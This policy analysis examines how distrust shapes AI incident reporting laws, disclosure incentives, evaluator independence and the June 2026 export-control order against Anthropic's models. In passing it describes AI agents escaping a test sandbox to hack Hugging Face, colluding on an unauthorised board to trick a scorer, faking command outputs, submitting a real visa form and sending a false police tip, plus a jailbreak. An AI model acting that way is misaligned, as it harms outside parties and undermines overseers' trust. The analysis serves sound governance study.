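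## How lost trust would affect the reporting of AI incidents

Distrust of AI companies does most of its harm by changing what people do. An incident report describes an AI failure or near miss and is sent to an authority or published so that others can learn or act. It helps only if someone files it, someone else believes it, and officials can find it among false reports. Attacks on trust could interfere with all three steps, though a company with a legal duty to report is less free to stay silent.

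### Who must report what, and to whom

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers developers of the most advanced AI models, those trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations. These developers must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days of discovering it. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, they must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

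The definition of a critical safety incident is narrow. It includes deaths and injuries that result from someone stealing or tampering with a model, or from the developer losing control of one. It also includes catastrophes, such as a cyberattack by an unsupervised model that does more than $1 billion of damage. The only category that doesn't require harm is a model deceiving its developer to get around controls or monitoring. That deception counts only if it shows a materially increased risk of catastrophe and happens outside a test designed to provoke it.

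New York's RAISE Act and a similar law in Illinois take effect at the start of 2027. Fischer and Presta (2026) note in *AI Goes Off Script* that both shorten the reporting deadline to 72 hours but keep essentially the same definition of an incident. The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to report "serious incidents" to the EU's AI Office without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice adds deadlines of 2 to 15 days for a first report, depending on the type of harm.

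On October 9, 2026, the White House also demanded that AI companies disclose incidents. Anthropic had told the government about a test model that was meant to fill in a practice copy of a visa form. When the practice form failed to load, the model found the real one on a State Department website and submitted it (Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*). Leaders of the Super Intelligence Force, a new federal task force on AI, responded that all AI companies "must immediately disclose incidents involving their models". They called this "not optional" but did not specify any penalty in their statement (Curi, Caputo and Fried (2026), in *Anthropic breaches spark White House AI reporting mandate*). The task force did not discuss new laws or rules at its first official meeting six days later (Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with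 a 120-day clock*).

| Rule | What a developer must report | To whom | How fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Certain deaths and injuries, catastrophes, and some deception of the developer by its model | Office of Emergency Services | 15 days, or 24 hours to an appropriate authority if lives are at imminent risk |
| New York's RAISE Act (from 2027) | Essentially the same | The state government | 72 hours |
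| EU AI Act | Death or serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure, violations of fundamental rights, serious harm to property or the environment | EU AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities | Without undue delay |
| White House demand | "Incidents", without a definition | Not fully specified; officials told Anthropic to inform the affected parties and the public | "Immediately" |

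These duties have large gaps. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. A California official told state legislators that the attack "did not meet the threshold" for a report, according to Mission Local. OpenAI did notify the EU's AI Office, which judged the disclosure insufficient and opened an investigation. But Fischer and Presta think it's unclear whether OpenAI had to report the attack, because the European definition arguably doesn't cover it. Under the European Commission's guidance, cybersecurity breaches count, but the guidance isn't binding.

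Federal agencies have since published a much broader definition. NIST, NSA and CISA's *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response in Super Intelligence Training* (2026) describes a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed it to take and that compromise its operator's rules or security. Nobody has to be hurt, so the Hugging Face attack would clearly count. The document recommends telling the affected parties, the government and the public, but all its recommendations are voluntary.

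Much of what companies report stays confidential. California exempts incident reports from its public records law. State officials may share them with the legislature and the governor, but even those copies may omit what companies call trade secrets (CalMatters, 2025). From 2027, the Office of Emergency Services will publish anonymised, aggregated information once a year, according to McGuireWoods (2025). The EU's AI Office must also protect trade secrets and other confidential information that developers send it.

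### When hiding an incident pays

As in the earlier example of a cover-up, a developer that considers only its own interests will disclose an incident if

cost of disclosure < chance of exposure × cost of exposure.

Suppose disclosing an incident costs a developer 10 units in bad press, lawyers' fees and lost customers. Exposure after a cover-up costs 40, and the chance of exposure is 30%. Hiding the incident then costs 12 on average, so the developer discloses it. If attacks on public trust raise the cost of disclosure to 15 and change nothing else, the developer hides the incident. But if they raise both costs by half, to 15 and 60, hiding it costs 18 on average and the developer still discloses it.

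A campaign may therefore leave reporting unchanged if it makes people angrier about every AI failure, but it will reduce reporting if it punishes companies for disclosing failures. Fake accounts could do this by ignoring companies that publish nothing and treating every published incident as proof that a company's models are out of control. General cynicism could also reduce reporting. If people already assume that all AI companies hide their accidents, they learn little when one is caught, and the company's loss from exposure might fall from 40 to 30. The expected loss from hiding would then be 9, less than the original 10 for disclosure.

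The chance of exposure also depends on the type of incident. If a model breaks into another company's systems, that company may notice and tell the press, but when an incident stays inside the developer's own systems, usually only the staff know. Suppose the chance of exposure is 60% when there is an outside victim and 5% when there isn't. If exposure would do the developer 40 units of harm, the expected harm from hiding is 24 for the break-in and 2 for the internal incident. The developer would disclose the break-in even after attacks had raised the harm from disclosure to 15, and it would hide the internal incident even if nobody had attacked its reputation. Attacks change the decision only when the expected harm from hiding is close to the harm from disclosure.

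Companies have kept quiet about incidents with outside victims too. Google took nearly two months to disclose that its Gemini model had hacked three companies during an outside lab's test, and disclosed it only when *The Wall Street Journal* asked for comment. *A string of controversies hits OpenAI, Anthropic* (Forlini, 2026) says that OpenAI knew its agents had hijacked the German wiki but did not report it. Fischer and Presta recount that OpenAI took a month to tell the government after discovering the breach of the Australian Medicare portal, and then emailed a general public inbox. OpenAI later apologised and admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings before completing its investigation.

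No evidence suggests that fear of smears caused these delays, since embarrassment or cautious lawyers would explain them just as well. Incidents that nobody outside the companies has discovered also cannot be counted. KQED notes that nobody in Sacramento or Washington can say how often models in development have gone rogue at companies that decided not to mention it.

Honest oversight can also discourage disclosure. In September, after OpenAI had disclosed the Hugging Face attack, California's attorney general opened an investigation and later subpoenaed the company. Duball's *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices* also mentions reports of a federal probe into OpenAI and other developers. These inquiries are reasonable, but a rival watching them may have concluded that it is safer not to disclose. SB 53 does little to offset this, because its maximum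 fine is $1 million per violation. If each unit in the example is worth $10 million, the maximum fine for one violation adds only 0.1 units to the cost of exposure.

Governments can reduce the cost of disclosure instead. In November the Super Intelligence Force urged agencies to limit regulatory liability for companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*. If such protection lowered the cost from 15 to 11, the developer in the example would disclose again despite continued attacks.

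### What pilots and hospital staff report

American aviation has tried industry-wide incident reporting for half a century. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain in Virginia on its approach to an airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but there was no system for warning pilots at other airlines.

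The Federal Aviation Administration set up a reporting programme in 1975, but pilots were reluctant to confess to the agency that could suspend their licences. NASA, which had no power to punish them, took over the collection of reports in 1976. It removes names and other identifying details before sharing what it learns. A pilot who unintentionally broke a rule and reports it within 10 days can usually avoid a penalty, but crimes and accidents are excluded. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, though nobody knows how many it would receive without these protections.

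Denmark provides better evidence because its rules changed abruptly. Danish air traffic controllers used to risk punishment for mistakes they reported, and journalists could obtain the reports under freedom of information law. In 2001 parliament made reports confidential and protected controllers from punishment for most mistakes they reported. *A Roadmap to a Just Culture* (2004), by the Global Aviation Information Network, says that reports rose from 15 in the last year of the old system to 980 in the first year of the new one.

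Many of the extra reports probably concerned trivial events. But controllers had always been legally required to report aircraft passing too close to each other, and those reports rose from about 15 a year to between 40 and 50. If the true number of close passes didn't change, controllers had been hiding roughly two-thirds of them. Publicity for the new system may have contributed to the increase, but it is unlikely to have tripled the number of reports by itself.

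Evidence from medicine suggests that fear of blame is only one reason people don't report incidents. In 2012 the inspector general of the US health department found that hospitals' reporting systems had missed 86% of the events that harmed a sample of Medicare patients. Staff did not think they needed to report 62% of all the events. Evans and colleagues (2006) surveyed doctors and nurses in South Australia and found that the most common barrier to reporting was lack of feedback, named by about 58% of doctors and 62% of nurses.

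A good reporting culture can make an organisation look worse. In *Learning from Mistakes Is Easier Said Than Done*, Amy Edmondson (1996) studied drug errors in a small sample of eight hospital units and expected the best-led teams to have the fewest. They had more recorded errors, apparently because their nurses felt freer to admit them. The same problem affects AI companies. A developer that searches its test runs for misbehaviour, as Anthropic did, will find more incidents than one that doesn't look, and an attacker can make it seem less safe by accurately quoting both totals.

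Admitting mistakes may also lead to fewer lawsuits than organisations expect. The University of Michigan's hospitals began telling patients about errors and offering compensation when the hospitals were at fault. Kachalia and colleagues (2010) found that new legal claims then fell from about 7 to 4.5 per 100,000 patient encounters. Claims may have been falling elsewhere in Michigan too, so the policy may not explain the whole drop, but it did not cause the surge in lawsuits that many doctors had feared.

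In this comparison, pilots are more like AI companies' employees than the companies themselves. NASA can hide a pilot among hundreds of thousands of others, but only a handful of companies build the most advanced models, so a report about agents stealing the answers to a hacking test would immediately reveal which company wrote it. SB 53 protects employees who report serious dangers to the authorities, and it requires large developers to let them raise concerns anonymously inside the company.

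Narrow definitions of a reportable incident probably keep more AI incidents out of official records at present than fear of smears does. Even the broadest protections for companies that report would not have entitled California to a report on the Hugging Face attack.

### Disbelief after the Hugging Face attack

People may not believe a developer that reports an incident. The Hugging Face attack is the best test of this so far, because it sounded like science fiction and some commentators thought it was advertising.

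OpenAI was testing its models on ExploitGym, which measures how well AI can find and exploit software flaws. The models were supposed to have no direct access to the internet. *OpenAI Says Its Rogue AI Agent Didn’t Just Hack Hugging Face* (Gil, 2026) explains that they found a flaw in a server that stored software packages, used it to get online, and searched for the test's answers. The models apparently concluded that Hugging Face might have the answers.

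*Suspicion Grows About OpenAI's Tale About Its Rogue Hacker AI* (Wilkins, 2026) described OpenAI's account as scare tactics to manipulate public opinion. The article quoted John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell University, who said that if a company proclaims how dangerous its AI is, "investors will hear how powerful it is." He saw an early example in the release of GPT-2, a language model that OpenAI said in 2019 was too dangerous to release. Microsoft invested $1 billion in OpenAI later that year.

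This suspicion was reasonable, because people who think that a developer invents dangers for publicity should discount its warnings, as the earlier calculation with Bayes' rule showed. But two other companies also reported on the attack. Hugging Face announced the intrusion and attributed it to an autonomous AI agent system several days before OpenAI took responsibility. It published a detailed timeline on July 27, the same day as Wilkins's article. Two days later Modal, a cloud computing company, confirmed that the agent had used an application belonging to one of its customers.

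Neither company could see why the agents had attacked, so OpenAI gave the evaluator METR and the research group Redwood about 1,300 transcripts that included the agents' written reasoning. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) reports that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that 700 of them joined the attack. Their most common reason was to learn how the automatic scorer worked so that they could trick it. The investigators took no payment from OpenAI.

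The investigators still depended on OpenAI for the transcripts, and the agents had deliberately faked command outputs in more than 7% of them. Greenblatt describes the fakes as easy to notice, and the investigators found no case of agents successfully editing the original transcript records. OpenAI is very unlikely to have staged all this, because it would have had to invent more than a thousand consistent transcripts that also matched what Hugging Face had found on its own servers.

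A company can describe a real accident in a way that impresses investors, so whether OpenAI benefited from the publicity is a separate question from whether the accident was real. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* that OpenAI afterwards asked California to strengthen SB 53. The request could reflect real alarm, a wish to look responsible, or both. The independent investigation couldn't settle how well OpenAI had behaved, because OpenAI had excluded its safeguards, the extent of the security breach and its response from the investigation's scope.

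The disbelief seems to have done little practical harm. Within days, members of Congress introduced a bill requiring companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful models. But the investigators didn't publish their findings until August 26, more than a month after OpenAI's admission and the same day as OpenAI's technical report (Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). If other developers had urgently needed to fix the same weakness, a month of doubt could have been harmful.

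Later disclosures drew more anger than disbelief. On October 9 Anthropic published a report on several kinds of unintended behaviour by its models. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) reports that one model sent a false tip about a murder to police in Philadelphia. Anthropic said these cases had "minimal real-world impact", but the White House task force called them "unauthorized and fraudulent use of government and other systems". The police confirmed receiving the tip, and the State Department confirmed the visa applications that Anthropic had also disclosed, so there was little reason to suspect that Anthropic had made them up.

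All of these incidents affected someone outside the developer who could confirm them. If a company announced that an unreleased model had tried to sabotage its safety research, but that nobody outside the company was affected, a sceptic could reasonably ask for proof, and only an evaluator with access could provide it. METR has documented dozens of incidents across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder, and has called for deeper investigation of the most serious ones. If people stop believing evaluators, they will most easily dismiss reports of purely internal incidents, although these may give the earliest warning.

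### Too many reports to check

False reports can also keep an office from finding true ones. Suppose an office receives 100 true and 100 mistaken reports a year and has the staff to check 200. It checks them all and finds every true one. If an attacker then submits 1,800 forgeries and the office picks 200 of the 2,000 reports at random, it will find about 200 × 100/2,000 = 10 true ones.

A quick first screening helps only if it is accurate. Suppose it lets through 90% of honest reports, whether true or mistaken, and the office then checks a random selection of up to 200 of the reports that pass.

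| Forgeries the screening removes | Reports left to choose from | True reports the office finds |
|---|---|---|
| No screening | 2,000 | 10 |
| 50% | 1,080 | 17 |
| 90% | 360 | 50 |
| 99% | 198 | 90 |

Screening that removes half the forgeries barely helps, because the remaining 900 still outnumber the honest reports five to one. Even the best screening in the table rejects 10 true reports because they look false.

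An office could instead check known sources first. SB 53 does something like this, since the state "shall" review reports from developers but only "may" review reports from members of the public. Suppose developers sent 80 of the true reports and 20 of the mistaken ones. The office would check all 100 and have 100 checks left for the other 1,900 reports, which include only 20 true ones. It would find about one of those 20, for a total of about 81 true reports, but would miss nearly every true report from the public, including those about incidents a developer had hidden.

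The United States has run an open system of this kind for vaccines, the Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS), since 1990. Anyone can report a health problem that followed a vaccination, whether or not the vaccine caused it. James Laidler, a doctor, tested the system by reporting that a flu vaccine had turned him into the Incredible Hulk. The report stayed in the database until an official called him and he agreed to withdraw it.

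People with an interest in the result can also distort such a database without lying. Goodman and Nordin (2006), in *Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System Reporting Source*, found that most of the reports about thimerosal, a preservative once common in vaccines, and many of those about autism arose from lawsuits. Anyone who counted the reports without knowing this could have mistaken lawyers' activity for a medical trend.

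The US Vaccine Adverse Event Reporting System (VAERS) publishes the reports it receives, and during the pandemic many people treated them as a count of people harmed by vaccines. In May 2021 the television host Tucker Carlson told viewers that 3,362 people had apparently died after getting a Covid-19 vaccine. More than 100 million Americans had received at least one dose by then, so far more than 3,362 of them would have died afterward from unrelated causes.

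But closing VAERS to outsiders would have been a mistake. In April 2021 officials paused the use of Johnson & Johnson's Covid-19 vaccine after six reports of a rare type of blood clot, out of nearly seven million doses given. They could detect such a weak signal because they request medical records for serious cases and can compare the reports with other health data. They treat a report as a reason to investigate, rather than as proof that the vaccine caused harm.

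People misused VAERS mainly by misreading honest reports. A closer precedent for mass forgery is the Federal Communications Commission's 2017 consultation on rules for internet providers. New York's attorney general found in 2021 that nearly 18 million of the more than 22 million comments were fake. One college student had sent 7.7 million of the fake comments with automated software, and a campaign funded by the broadband industry had produced another 8.5 million.

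People can also flood a reporting channel without meaning to attack it. Daniel Stenberg, who leads the development of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, complained in 2025 that volunteers were wasting time on worthless machine-written reports of security flaws. Only about 5% of that year's submissions had turned out to be genuine vulnerabilities. Most of the senders probably just wanted the reward, which the project stopped paying in January 2026.

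California's form for reporting AI incidents asks only for a date, a short description, the reasons the incident qualifies and whether it involved internal use of a model. A chatbot could invent all of this in seconds, though nobody has shown that forgeries have flooded an office that collects such reports. An office could ask for supporting evidence, such as the original files discussed earlier, and handle reports that include it faster. It should still accept reports from people who have only a screenshot, even if those take longer to process.

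Companies can avoid a flood of forged reports by accepting no reports from outsiders. Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined 264 companies that sell AI products and found that 36% had no channel for reporting security flaws. Only 18% mentioned AI risks in their policies. Most of the companies without a channel had presumably never set one up, but a wave of forgeries would give others a good excuse to close theirs.

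### Confidential reports and the public's claim to know

Confidentiality makes reporting less damaging for developers and gives attackers less material to quote out of context. It also protects information that a criminal could use, such as how a model escaped its test environment. The Danish air traffic controllers had feared press coverage as well as punishment, so protection from punishment alone might not have persuaded them to report.

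Members of the public bear some of the risk from AI models, but when incident reports are secret, they can't tell whether a developer is improving or whether the regulator is doing its job. Even legislators may not know. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the California assembly's privacy and consumer protection committee, said in August 2026 that it was "unclear to date if anyone is actually complying with SB 53". A lack of reports could mean that no serious incidents have occurred, that the definition is too narrow, or that companies are breaking the law.

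Secrecy also helps forgers. If people know that a state office holds reports they can't read, a forger can publish a fake one and claim it came from that office. The office could deny having the report, but people who suspect it of protecting the industry might not believe the denial.

As a compromise, Charnock and colleagues propose that developers give the public high-level summaries of information about the models they use internally, and give sensitive details to regulators and trusted third parties. They acknowledge that this can't remove the risk that a regulator will dislike what it reads. That limitation is good, because a reporting system that never caused a developer any trouble would be of little use.

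In aviation, confidentiality depends on severity. NASA's reports on near misses are anonymous, but a separate federal agency investigates serious accidents and publishes findings that name the airline. A similar rule for AI would let developers report near misses confidentially but require them to disclose publicly when a model harms an outsider or enters an outsider's systems. Developers should tell the affected people at once, without waiting for the public report, because a company like Hugging Face might otherwise spend days looking for a human intruder.

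GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* recommends extending mandatory reporting to near misses and to incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. It also recommends requiring outsiders to investigate the serious ones, and having governments test legal protection for companies that report early and candidly. The protection needs limits like those in aviation, or a reckless company could escape the consequences of a disaster by reporting it promptly. A company should also lose the protection if it leaves out facts it knows.

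The broader duty would bring in many more reports, so the regulator would need more staff to check them. Each quarter, it could publish how many reports it had received, sorted by type, and how many it had investigated, without revealing anything that would help a hacker. For incidents that affected outsiders, it could commit to publishing the details by a set date, perhaps 90 days after the first report, unless a specific security flaw remained unfixed. The developer would then know what would become public and when, and an attacker who leaked the report early would make it public only a few weeks sooner.

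## How lost trust would affect evaluators, regulators and warnings

An incident report protects people only if somebody with power acts on it. Often that person is an official who must decide quickly whether to believe a company or its accuser, and who can check little of what either says. The US government made such a decision in June 2026, when it issued an order that led Anthropic to withdraw its two most capable models.

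### The order against Fable 5 and Mythos 5

Mythos 5 is unusually good at finding and exploiting flaws in software, so Anthropic gave it only to selected organisations. On June 9 it released Fable 5, the same model with safeguards meant to keep the public from using those skills for attacks. Researchers at Amazon, one of Anthropic's largest investors, soon found a "jailbreak", a way around the safeguards. *The week that changed AI* (Herrera and Nolan, 2026) reports that Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the jailbreak on June 11 during a call with White House officials about something else, and then told the Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent.

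The next afternoon the Commerce Department told Anthropic that it needed a licence to let any foreign national use either model, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably tell which users were foreign nationals, so by about 10 p.m. it had switched both models off for everyone. Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls this the first known use of American export controls against a particular frontier model.

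Anthropic complained that the letter did not explain the security concern and that officials had described their evidence only verbally. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* said the technique amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws, and that this had turned up a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. Katie Moussouris, a security executive to whom Anthropic showed Amazon's report, agreed, saying in Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026) that the government's response seemed "way out of line" with what the report contained.

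Officials said they had spent hours asking Anthropic to cooperate. David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, wrote that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix the jailbreak and had said it was not serious. A source cited in Albergotti's *White House's export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) said officials also suspected that a China-linked group had used Mythos. Anthropic says nobody raised this suspicion during those conversations. Jeffrey Kessler, who runs the export control bureau, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks, according to S&P Global (2026). In Axios' *How the world's top AI models were revived* (2026), a US official also says the government ran its own tests, but does not make clear whether it finished them before sending the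 letter.

Anthropic sent engineers to Washington. The same official said that the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Commerce Department, and the National Security Agency found the company's first fixes inadequate. Anthropic then trained a new filter that blocked Amazon's technique more than 99% of the time, though it also blocked more harmless programming requests. The government lifted the order on June 30. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that every other model the company tried, including much weaker ones, could reproduce the one attack demonstration in Amazon's report. It also says that CAISI considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. According to Spencer Fane's *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter ending the controls listed three commitments by Anthropic, including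 one to inform the government of malicious activity.

### Acting on an allegation

There is no evidence that Amazon's report was false. Anthropic confirmed that the technique worked and disputed only its importance. The case therefore shows how officials treat an allegation against a company they don't fully trust. They took about a day to act on it and 18 days to reverse the order.

They had believed Anthropic's warning that Mythos was dangerous, but not its reassurance about Fable. Anthropic was partly responsible for this. Herrera and Nolan cite a *Washington Post* report that Anthropic had added about 50 organisations to a list of 111 that the government had approved for access to Mythos. One was a South Korean telecommunications firm that officials suspected of ties to China.

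Officials also have a good reason to act before they are sure. Suppose that suspending a safe model costs $1 billion, and leaving a dangerous one online causes $50 billion of damage. To minimise the expected loss, they should suspend the model if

p × 50 > (1 − p) × 1,

where p is the chance that it is dangerous. That is true whenever p is above about 2%. A forger would then need to make officials only slightly worried, not convince them. The best protection is to check the allegation quickly, since a false alarm that officials settle in two days costs much less than one that takes them 18.

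An allegation like Amazon's is hard to fake, because anyone with access to the model can try the same prompts. Amazon also gave its name and had billions of dollars invested in the company it was accusing. A forged memo about a hidden accident would be much harder to check, but it would probably come from a less credible source.

The public could check almost nothing because the government had not disclosed the order, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*. Two Democrats and two Republicans in the House asked the Commerce Department what standards of evidence it had applied (the Office of Congressman Sam Liccardo's *Bipartisan Members of Congress Seek Transparency on Frontier AI Export Controls* (2026)). In *The Once And Future Fable #3*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz argued that the White House needs the power to take a model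 like Fable offline, but that the evidence in this case was very weak.

Some people suspected the government of retaliating against Anthropic for refusing to let the Pentagon use its models for autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance. Sacks denied any connection. Without the evidence, outsiders could only choose whom to believe. A government suspected of retaliation will find it harder to win support even for an order it can fully justify.

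### What evaluators need from developers and from the public

An evaluator could have told the public whether Amazon's finding was serious, but only if it had access to the models and people believed it. The private evaluators METR and Apollo Research rely on developers to let them examine unreleased models, and government bodies such as CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute mostly do too. President Trump's executive order of June 2 set up a voluntary system for developers to share a model with the government up to 30 days before its release. But governments have more leverage than METR. Kessler told the House committee that companies now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate.

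Evaluators need more access than they used to get. They often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the behaviour behind the Hugging Face attack, because that behaviour arose much earlier in development. A finished model may also behave better because it recognises that it is being tested, and testing the model alone reveals little about how well the company monitors it.

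Developers have begun to give outside evaluators more access. On October 15, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a team from METR had begun to receive access similar to an employee's, and that METR would publish its risk assessments. A month later, OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the agreements but pointed out that they provided less than the employee-level access Sam Altman had promised in September.

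A private evaluator can't fine a developer or stop a release, so its influence depends on people trusting its findings. Its access to developers also depends partly on that trust, because a developer gains little from letting in an evaluator whose approval people don't believe. If a smear campaign targeted METR, it could lose access as well as readers, even if developers knew the accusations were false.

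### Conflicts of interest that an attacker could use

Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some evaluators for their close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with limited resources and whose donors have funded much of the work on AI safety. The more specific criticisms come from people writing under their own names, and many are accurate.

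Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can revoke whatever authority it gives METR. Gyges also quotes METR's statement that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies and that it shares a building with some of those employees. In *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation*, Bak-Coleman (2026) found the same people and funders recurring across the AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations. The head of Guidelight, one of the members, used to advise OpenAI on policy and ethics.

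The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter with more than 100 signatories, says that AI companies should not own or govern evaluators, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on their findings. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) identifies several gaps in the forum's longer standard, AEF-1.

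| What an attacker could truthfully say | What answers it | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| METR uses large amounts of free computing from companies it assesses | METR takes no money from AI companies and discloses the free use | A company could withdraw it |
| METR's staff have friends at AI companies | METR has a conflict-of-interest policy and discloses in its reports any conflicts it could not remove | The friendships |
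| Evaluators' staff come from AI companies or may go to them | AEF-1 includes a check on employment | It misses recent jobs, past consulting and pending offers, according to Bak-Coleman |
| Evaluators' donors may own shares in AI companies | METR refuses donations from employees of the leading developers | AEF-1 lets donors keep their stakes undisclosed, according to Bak-Coleman |
| An evaluator that criticises a developer may not be invited back | The forum's letter demands full editorial control for evaluators | The developer still decides on future access |

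Some of these conflicts are hard to avoid. Elizabeth Barnes, METR's founder, says METR has to hire people who might otherwise work for the developers, since few others can follow the companies' increasingly complex safety arguments. An evaluator with no ties to the industry would look more independent but might miss more problems.

The last conflict in the table is the most serious. *Who Funds the Watchdogs* describes how METR found donors outside the usual network to avoid depending on any one donor, but argues that it still depended on companies for access. A law could give evaluators a right of access, and someone other than the developer could choose and pay them.

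There is good evidence that how auditors are hired, paid and checked affects whether they report honestly. In 2013, Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment with 473 polluting factories in the Indian state of Gujarat. Normally each factory hired its own auditor. In the experimental group, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and checked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory had met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things together, so it doesn't show how much each contributed.

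Disclosure gives critics material to use against METR. Gyges took some of the best evidence against METR from METR's own report, and a less scrupulous writer could quote the same sentence and leave out METR's refusal to take companies' money. But METR would have been harmed more if it had hidden the information and been found out.

### The Stanford Internet Observatory

Researchers who studied false claims online have already faced something like a campaign against evaluators. Alex Stamos, a former head of security at Facebook, founded the Stanford Internet Observatory in 2019. During the 2020 American election, the observatory and several partners told social media platforms about posts they considered misleading. By their own count, they flagged fewer than 5,000 links, and the platforms labelled, removed or restricted about 35% of them.

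Critics accused the observatory of helping the government censor Americans. Republicans on the House Judiciary Committee subpoenaed Stanford in 2023, and activists sued it. In June 2024 Platformer reported that Stanford had spent millions of dollars on legal fees and that the observatory would do no more research on elections. Platformer also reported that Stamos had left and that the university had not renewed the contract of the research manager, Renée DiResta. Stanford denied that it was dismantling the observatory because of outside pressure. It said the founding grants were running out and work on child safety would continue.

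The critics had a case. State officials had reported posts to the partnership, which passed some on to platforms. An employee of one partner had also written in an email that the partnership was set up at a federal agency's request, though the observatory's staff disputed this and said the idea came from students. A later project on vaccines told platforms that even true stories might deserve attention if they could put people off vaccination. Someone who believes the government should not influence which lawful opinions people can read has good reason to object to such arrangements, even if the platforms made every final decision. In *Murthy v. Missouri* (2024), the Supreme Court dismissed a related case against federal officials because the plaintiffs had not shown they had the right to sue, so it never decided whether the officials had broken the law.

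Other accusations were false, including the claim that the partnership had censored 22 million tweets. Researchers had counted that many tweets afterwards while studying how rumours spread. As in Pakistan, a true accusation probably made a false one easier to believe.

Because grants were also expiring, we can't tell how much of the decline the lawsuits and subpoenas caused. The legal actions very likely contributed, since they took up staff time and gave other donors a reason to stay away. The field survived, and the University of Washington, one of the partners, was still studying election rumours in 2024. But Stanford had an endowment of more than $30 billion to pay its lawyers, while METR depends on donations. A few years of subpoenas could occupy much of METR's staff without anybody proving that it did anything wrong.

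A second evaluator could take over some of METR's work, just as the University of Washington continued some of Stanford's. But it would need the developers' permission, and if it had the same donors and former colleagues as METR, it might face the same accusations.

### When officials dismiss a warning

In October 2025 Sacks accused Anthropic of a regulatory strategy "based on fear-mongering". Eight months later he defended an order that treated the company's model as a danger to national security. This time, according to Tom's Hardware's *US government warned Anthropic that Fable 5 had been jailbroken* (2026), he criticised the company for putting its product ahead of safety.

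President Trump's position on AI shifted quickly. On September 14, 2026, he called fears that AI would destroy humanity a "hoax", the Associated Press reported. On October 4 he announced the Super Intelligence Force, which within a week was demanding that companies disclose incidents. In November he told reporters that he didn't mind guardrails, according to Reuters, and then told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg.

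A president's statements about AI risk are therefore a poor guide to what the government will do about it. Trump may have changed his mind, or he may have thought extinction absurd but hacking a real danger. Either way, his disbelief did not last long enough, or spread widely enough within the government, to stop it from acting.

Suspicion about a person's motives can keep officials from examining evidence that they are able to check. In 2005 Harry Markopolos, a financial analyst, sent the US Securities and Exchange Commission a detailed memo arguing that Bernard Madoff's investment business was a fraud. The commission's inspector general later found that staff discounted the memo partly because they suspected Markopolos was a competitor seeking a reward. Madoff's fraud continued for three more years. Nobody had smeared Markopolos, and the staff also made plain mistakes, such as failing to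 verify Madoff's trades with outside parties.

An attacker who spread the idea that evaluators exaggerate for money could lead a busy official to disbelieve a warning. Even three weeks of disbelief would be serious if the warning concerned a model already in use, though the same delay would hardly matter for a warning about what AI may do in several years.

### Whether the most open developers lose most

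If attackers and officials use a company's disclosures against it, the most open companies may suffer most. The June order is some evidence for this. Sacks used Anthropic's past warnings against it, arguing that the company had lobbied for Mythos to be regulated as a cyberweapon. Anthropic's rivals faced no such order, although their models could find the same flaws, according to Anthropic's tests.

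Anthropic may have been singled out for the abilities of its model, Mythos, rather than for its candour. An administration official told Axios that no other model had matched Mythos. The long dispute over Pentagon contracts is another possible reason, though Sacks rejects that explanation.

Survey evidence doesn't show that openness reduces trust. Anthropic ranked far above OpenAI for reputation in the Axios Harris poll, though people like or dislike companies for many reasons besides openness.

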